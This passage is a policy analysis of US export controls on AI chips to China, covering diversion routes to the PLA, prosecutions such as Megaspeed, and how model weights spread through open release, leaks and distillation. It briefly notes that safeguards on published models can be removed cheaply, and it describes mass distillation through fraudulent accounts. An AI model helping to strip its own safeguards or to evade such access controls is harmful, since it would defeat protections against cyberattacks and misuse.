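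| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | 4,000 |

The H100 and H200 have more than three times the TPP that triggers the control regardless of density. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, has a TPP 32 points below the top of the lowest band and a density below that band's limit. Nvidia reduced both TPP and density by disabling much of the arithmetic capacity of a full-size die.

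Nvidia did not have to reduce the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory, because neither formula includes it. Bandwidth matters a great deal for inference because the hardware has to read practically all of the model's weights to generate each token for a single user. The example model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs two H20s or two H100s. Two H20s can read 8,000 gigabytes a second between them, so they could generate at most 8,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 57 tokens a second. Two H100s could generate at most about 48. The H100s are far better at training and at serving many users at once, but a headquarters with a few analysts would notice little difference.

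### The policy changes of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy almost freely, embargoed countries could buy practically nothing, and most others each faced a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though trusted companies had ways to get more. The rule also put certain model weights on the control list. Its official aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accept security conditions.

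Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Industry and allied governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, which later caused confusion.

Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the bureau told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a licence, as did other chips with the H20's memory or connection bandwidth. The bureau can impose such a requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the company said the government had promised it licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

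On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An application has to meet these conditions:

- **Performance:** The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
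- **Volume:** The total TPP shipped to China and Macau is at most half of what American customers have received of the same product.
- **American supply:** The sale does not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment, in the United States.
- **Customers:** No military, intelligence or weapons user gets the chips or remote access to them. The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives the bureau a list of remote users from China and seven other places.

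AMD's MI325X falls just within the ceilings, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, exceeds the TPP ceiling at about 36,000. Because a chip must already be on sale in America to qualify, Nvidia also cannot design another one for China to fit the limits.

The volume cap is generous. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, equal in TPP to 500,000 H100s. That is more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Nine months after restricting the H20, the US government was prepared to license a chip with nearly seven times its TPP.

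The safeguards against military use are the weakest part of the arrangement. The laboratory confirms what a chip can do, but no independent body confirms who uses it. The Chinese buyer is responsible for keeping its own country's military off its servers. The bureau may check certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but its officials can't visit a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent.

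The testing requirement also gives Washington a way to tax chips bound for China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and on 14 January the White House announced a 25% tariff on imported chips of this class. Morgan Lewis notes that chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. Trump linked the tariff to his earlier demand for 25% of the revenue from H200 sales.

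The new policy applies only to buyers in China and Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, under a requirement that took effect in November 2023. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when the government stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips go. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) stresses that this was already the law.

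### Renting chips in other countries

All these rules apply to the delivery of chips. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this was legal because of an opinion the bureau issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. Under that opinion, a company that provides cloud computing is not exporting anything, since the hardware stays where it is.

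The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 revision of the controls was meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up their own data centres abroad to train models, but it left them free to rent from others. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

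On 16 November 2026 the administration acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, keeps most of the old opinion but applies the restriction to the hardware. A supplier now needs a licence to deliver AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Owners and operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

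"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or in several that work as a unit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to work out whether their sites count as linked, and says some of the bureau's statements about the legality of past rentals are contestable.

The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824, the H100's score). At a third of their rated speed, these chips would need almost ten months to train the model with 70 billion weights. That is slow enough to hinder a company trying to keep up with the frontier, but the threshold hardly limits inference. Even at a tenth of their rated speed, the same chips could produce more than 500 answers of 1,000 tokens every second, probably more than a military planning staff would ever need. The new licence requirement would not apply to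 a data centre that rented out this much computing power.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The administration rejected worldwide licensing in 2025 but has now returned to licensing sales to a few friendly countries.

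China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). Trump had left for Asia on the day the rule came out and expected to meet Xi Jinping there. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI. The Treasury is not normally in charge of export controls, but its secretary, Scott Bessent, has spoken for the administration on both chip sales to China and the military understanding with it.

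### What the rules are for

The US government justified the first rules on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that models trained on advanced chips could improve weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance, and that China wanted such models to surpass American military power. But officials also had a broader aim. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rules, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

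In 2025 officials began to describe chip sales to China as a security policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the H20 that Washington should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". When the Bureau of Industry and Security made H200 sales to China possible, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule is meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a goal that the United States could meet with a very small lead.

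The November 2026 rule again gives military reasons for the controls, listing weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The accompanying press release also promises to promote American technology around the world. The newer aims add to the older ones, and whether the controls seem to be working depends on the aim. Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, which suggests success if the goal is a large lead. But DeepSeek appears repeatedly in Chinese military procurement documents, which suggests the controls are failing to keep AI from the PLA. A licensed sale of 500,000 H200s would bring in revenue and might take customers from Huawei, but it would also shrink the lead. Its effect on the PLA would depend on which models Chinese companies trained with the chips and who used them.

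The government's several aims conflict whenever a particular chip comes up for a licence, and the H20 and H200 decisions show that their order of priority can change within months. That makes the controls a poor basis for a long-term limit on military AI. The military aim is also the hardest for outsiders to assess. Sales appear in company accounts, and analysts can estimate production, but the law generally requires the bureau to keep licensing information confidential, so the public can't tell how many applications the bureau has refused because it suspected a military user.

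## How restricted computing power still reaches armed forces

A buyer who expects the bureau to refuse a licence has little reason to apply for one. Court cases, official investigations and Chinese purchasing records point to four other ways of getting restricted computing power, not all of them illegal. Dealers resell chips through third countries, intermediaries inside China supply the army, Chinese companies buy through subsidiaries abroad, and data centres rent out computing time.

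### Four routes around the licence

Resale through third countries usually depends on a lie about who will use the goods. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), prosecutors accuse three officers of the Aperia group of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were ordering. A fourth defendant, who controlled a different company, allegedly told Supermicro that this company would keep its servers and lease them to others.

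All four are charged with fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison for each count. Singapore is prosecuting them under its own law for deceiving suppliers, not for breaking American export rules. The profits can be large. Prosecutors say one defendant put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that American prosecutors charged two US citizens and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send servers to China through a Thai company. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". That may well be true, but a buyer that Nvidia turns down can still try the server makers that buy many of its chips, or the companies they sell to.

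Inside China, intermediaries supply the PLA. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified seven vendors of AI chips to the Chinese military, none of which was on an American end-user list. CSET compared a crackdown on such vendors to "whack-a-mole", because chips are hard to track and another company can easily take over the business. Bresnick of CSET sees no sign that American companies supply the PLA directly and thinks third-party distributors probably do.

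These intermediaries can sometimes supply chips that were imported legally. Chinese dealers could buy A100s freely until late August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that exporting them required a licence, and A800s until the US revised its export rules in October 2023. Export restrictions don't remove the chips already in China.

Chinese companies have also bought AI chips through subsidiaries and affiliates abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it is, so a subsidiary can avoid the requirement only by hiding its ownership or finding a gap in the rules. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that American rules don't forbid selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Aivres, the US affiliate of the Chinese server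 maker Inspur, can therefore buy them without a licence, although Inspur is on the Entity List.

Renting is the simplest route, because the chips never have to enter China. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train their language models on advanced American chips in other countries. This was legal until November 2026, and smaller rentals are still legal. The PLA has also tried to rent computing power. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 request by a PLA unit for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. One or two dozen modern servers, with about 1,140 processor cores in total, could deliver that many core hours in a year.

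### What the prosecutions show

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men with conspiring to divert servers containing American AI technology to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The co-founder allegedly helped find the Chinese buyers, according to Fortune (2026). The indictment covers about $2.5 billion in server purchases during 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest, of which about $510 million in American-assembled systems allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the men used false records and staged inspections to mislead the US government and the compliance staff of Supermicro, which is not a defendant.

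These are allegations, and the amounts are in dollars. If a server with eight chips cost $400,000, the $510 million would have bought about 10,000 chips.

The case is one of several. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration. The investigations involved semiconductors worth billions of dollars. That month, Singapore charged another executive over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

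Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on 5 December 2026 that the week's hearings in Congress had failed in their most important aim, which was to find out how many Nvidia chips had been diverted.

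Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the main witness before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Asked about smuggling, he answered, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the senators that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

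His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more guarded. Huang writes that he does not think Nvidia ever supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed" was passing them on to China. This claim is narrow, since the export regulations also count being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. Huang also concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asks for a partnership with the government. Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer and introduced software meant to help detect diverted chips.

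Sending advanced chips to anyone in China requires a licence, so prosecutors in smuggling cases only have to show that the chips were going there without one. They don't have to find out who would use them. This makes convictions easier, but it also means that a successful prosecution may reveal nothing about the PLA.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), Cadence accepted a $95 million penalty in July 2025 in a settlement over chip design software. The company admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to developers of supercomputers for China's military. The recipients' identity mattered to the case because they were on the Entity List.

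### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in about two years, according to press reports that Evertiq cites. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) also reports a suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access to the chips, which is legally very different from diverting them.

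Tom Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, described Megaspeed in a letter to the Commerce Secretary as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. McGuire, relying partly on reporting by the New York Times, adds that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean company in November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules to block sales to companies headquartered in China. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to be its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Its suppliers shipped the chips without licences because on paper it was a Singaporean company.

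The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises. McGuire reports that Megaspeed nevertheless kept receiving AI chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

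Singapore has been investigating since February 2025. It found that servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and its police have tried to establish whether they were then sent elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offence. They warned her for understating her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore.

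On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and related companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but did not claim that any diversion had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the seven listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country's own investigation was continuing (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, and it has hired a US law firm to count all its chips.

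Even if that count shows that every chip is in a data centre in Southeast Asia, Megaspeed may have broken the law, because it would have needed licences to buy the chips if it was controlled from China. If it really was Singaporean and only rented computing time to Alibaba, its business was probably legal until November 2026. Alibaba would have been able to use the chips in either case. The PLA can obtain Alibaba's models, some of which are free to download, so the arrangement could have benefited the Chinese military even if no chips entered China.

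### What Chinese purchasing records show

The best public evidence on the PLA itself comes from tenders and contract awards, many of which Chinese military units publish online. Three studies have searched these records for AI. CSET produced two, *Silicon Twist* and *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). WireScreen, a commercial data firm, produced the third, which Costello (2026) summarises in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* gives the years that WireScreen covered.

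| Study | Records examined | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silicon Twist* | 66,000 purchase records | 2020 | 24 contracts for 97 AI chips |
| *China's Military AI Wish List* | Thousands of tenders | 2023–2024 | Many small requests for AI, from target recognition to decision support |
| WireScreen | More than 3,800 procurement records | 2019–2025 | Network of 374 companies; restricted Nvidia chips still requested after successive rounds of controls |

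*Silicon Twist* examined PLA purchasing records from before the October 2022 controls. Only about one record in 2,750 was a contract for AI chips, and these contracts covered 97 chips, an average of four each. Nvidia, Intel, Microsemi and Xilinx (now part of AMD) had designed nearly all of them. CSET found no public orders for high-end Chinese-designed chips. The PLA bought the American chips legally through ordinary dealers, and the study concluded that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export licence from any government.

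CSET therefore recommended controls based on a chip's technical features, which is roughly what the Commerce Department introduced later that year. But CSET also warned that an embargo on all AI chips for China would alienate partner countries and damage the American chip industry.

The *Wish List* study covers the first two years after those controls. Bresnick reports that many of the tenders were for fairly small sums with short deadlines, which he takes as a sign that the PLA wants to find out quickly and cheaply which technologies work. In follow-up research, he and McFaul found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to research how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July, another buyer requested a server with H20s for simulations.

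WireScreen found A100, H100, A800 and H800 chips in the records of operational units, cyber warfare units and defence institutions on the Entity List. Costello, a former White House cyber official, writes that military buyers came to rely more on intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing power. He also found that American chips were often disguised in the records as parts of "domestic" Chinese servers.

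A tender shows only what a military unit wanted and thought it had some chance of getting. A contract award is better evidence because a supplier has promised to deliver, but the supplier may still fail or substitute another product. WireScreen's title describes the PLA as "procuring" Nvidia chips, while The Wire China's article on the same records describes it as trying to get around the controls. The second wording is safer where the record is only a tender.

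Published tenders may also miss the most important purchases, because an army is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't estimate from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses. The number of requests can't be compared across studies either, because the studies searched different kinds of record with different aims. They do show that Chinese military units kept asking for specific American chips years after the United States had restricted them, and that some units did so publicly.

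### Buyers that officials cannot separate

*Silicon Twist* also found that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies. These purchases are a more basic problem for export controls than smuggling, because they don't require anyone to deceive the authorities.

Suppose a Chinese university buys a server for its computer science department, where students use it for research on satellite images. Two years later the department sells the PLA a program that recognises ships. The university is still the true end user, and the server is still on campus. Under an end-user control, officials judge the buyer at the time of the sale, when there may be no military project to discover. Chips also aren't used up as uranium is, so the same server can process medical images in the morning and images of ships in the afternoon.

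Beijing encourages such dealings under a policy called military-civil fusion, intended to help the armed forces benefit from civilian research and industry. The tenders suggest that the policy works at least in part. CSET's researchers have seen the PLA ask for drones from DJI, robot dogs from Unitree and algorithms from iFlytek, all of which have large civilian businesses. Language models are the clearest case. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a system built on a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and comparing images. Another tender was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. The PLA has to get China's most capable models from civilians because, according to McFaul and Bresnick, commercial laboratories develop them rather than the government.

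The United States could add DeepSeek or a particular university to the Entity List, as it has done with many similar organisations. But the PLA can download a published model without signing a contract or becoming a customer, so there may be no connection for officials to find. Adding more names does not solve this, which is why the United States turned to country-wide rules in 2022. The licences for H200s brought the problem back, because they depend on Chinese buyers keeping the chips from military users.

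### Does the PLA depend on American chips?

Huang has long argued that restricted computing power doesn't reach China's armed forces. McFaul and Bresnick quote him as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons, and that China does not need them to build its military. He has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it isn't absurd. An army has good reason to distrust hardware that an adversary designed, and many of the tenders in CSET's collection require domestic technology.

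The records contradict part of his argument. PLA units have repeatedly named Nvidia products in tenders, and the nominee to lead the US National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips. The disguised servers in WireScreen's records suggest that some "domestic" equipment is domestic only on the outside. But none of this proves that the PLA depends on American chips. A laboratory that asks for H100s evidently prefers them, perhaps because its software already runs on them, but it might manage with Huawei's chips if it had to.

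WireScreen concluded that export controls caused "friction and shortages" without stopping the PLA's access, which fits both the tenders and the prosecutions. A military buyer who has to go through a shell company presumably pays more, waits longer and can't get support from Nvidia when something breaks. These problems add up for an army that wants to run AI in every headquarters, but they matter much less to a single project. Bresnick thinks a lack of advanced hardware may hold back the PLA's wider plans.

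The request for sixteen H100s indicates the scale of such a project. A model with 70 billion weights, about the size of the DeepSeek model that the laboratory wanted to use, fits on two H100s, so sixteen could run eight copies at once. The laboratory could also use the chips to adapt the model to military work by training it further on specialised documents. Training on 100 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred books, takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their rated speed would finish in a little over two hours.

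The same sixteen chips would need about 38 years to train the model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. To finish a run a hundred times larger, closer to frontier scale, within 100 days, a developer would need around 220,000 H100s, nearly 14,000 times as many as the laboratory requested.

Export controls therefore have to be far tighter to stop a military project than to slow a frontier developer. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If customs officers and prosecutors had stopped 99% of them, the remaining 1,400 would still have been enough for 87 projects like the laboratory's. Renting chips is no harder at this scale, since sixteen H100s are about 2% of the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

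Good models can also come from clusters small enough for smugglers to supply, such as the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. But a company that needed 220,000 H100s would have to smuggle more chips than CNAS's middle estimate of the number smuggled into all of China in 2024. It would then have to run them in a few very large data centres, whose cooling units analysts can count in satellite images.

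## How trained models spread and how export law treats them

Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 AI chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. He puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to four bits each, as is common for large models, they take up 1.4 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit office connection could transfer it in a little over three hours.

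### Control before and after training

"A few" chips is a slight understatement for a model of this size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3's weights takes 18 of them, or in practice three servers with eight chips each. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory asked for in 2025 would have been just too few. Memory is the main constraint because many large models must store all their weights but use only some of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is in Epoch AI's list of models, has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion per token.

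Even so, 24 chips are far easier to hide than 10,000. A government trying to contain a finished model would have to watch every server room with space for three machines.

A single failure of export controls also matters more after training, because anyone who obtains one copy of a model's weights can make as many more as they like, while a buyer of smuggled chips has to smuggle in every additional chip. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggested in 2023 that governments might have to pair export controls on chips with export controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

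### Open release

Models usually spread because their developers publish them. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, but it still planned to release the weights within days. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights can make business sense because other companies then run the model on their own hardware, and it reaches far more users than Moonshot could serve. Publication therefore lets a Chinese developer short of chips partly get around export controls, since whoever runs the model supplies the computing power.

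Published models spread quickly as developers download and adapt them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 models that others had derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to a summary by longform.social. In late 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, came from Chinese laboratories.

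A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party compares these models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. The committees consider models harder to deal with because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with cyberattacks, for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

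One of the developers in the report, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), is on the Entity List, but anyone can still download its models.

Mozilla, a strong supporter of open software, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither government could recall model files that people have already downloaded.

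### Leaks and theft

In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model with 70 billion weights appeared online without explanation, and the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, who could then pass them on.

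*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a more recent incident involving a model whose developer had kept the weights to itself. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, by guessing where it was located online. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, they seem only to have used the model on someone else's servers without authorisation. Such users can ask questions until the company locks them out, but they can't copy the model, retrain it or run it on a military network.

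American officials worry more about a foreign state copying the weights themselves. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood listed espionage among the methods that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives use against American AI developers. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need 13 days to extract 1.4 terabytes, which gives the company time to notice. The thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the file further, but the stolen model will then perform somewhat worse.

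### Distillation

Distillation transfers part of what a model can do without transferring its weights. A developer sends questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

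*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents on the subject. For example, in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. The researchers also warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

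Companies distil models on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory names these three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and says they have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the advisory also recognises distillation as a legitimate research technique.

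Training the student model takes little hardware. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained a 1,000-token answer, the answers would total 16 billion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion weights on them would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ operations, about a thousandth of the number used to train the model originally. The PLA laboratory's sixteen H100s could do it in about two weeks.

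People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The computing figures are consistent with both views. A student can learn with a thousandth of the computing only if it is already a capable model, which Chinese companies have to train themselves. But answers from a better model may well supply the skills the student still lacks.

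Controls on chips and model weights both miss distillation, because only text crosses the border. When American officials complained in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard method and offered to act only where it amounted to intellectual property theft. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that Washington's countermeasures will worry Chinese laboratories much.

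### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of keeping weights secret depends on how good the published alternatives are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of test results. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, and its *Open-weight models* adds one for cyber skills. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports results from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

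| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open model in cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
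| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones. An army's questions are mostly new, so the longer estimates are probably more relevant to military use. The figures also cover only publicly available closed models, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

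Cyber skills are the most directly military of these abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap there at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest closed models. The House committees are more alarmed and say nobody can still assume a safe lead of six months. But their main example is a Zhipu model that matched Mythos's cyber skills about five months after Anthropic held Mythos back, which is close to the other estimates. It is more worrying that Anthropic judged these skills too dangerous to release and anyone can now download a model with comparable ones.

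Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, and the lead among them changes quickly. CAISI (2026) thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable when it appeared in June 2026, a month before Kimi K3. An earlier version, GLM-5, works with Huawei's chips, according to CNAS (2026). In the United States, Amazon, Google and OpenAI have published weights, but generally not those of their best models.

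### What armed forces do with open models

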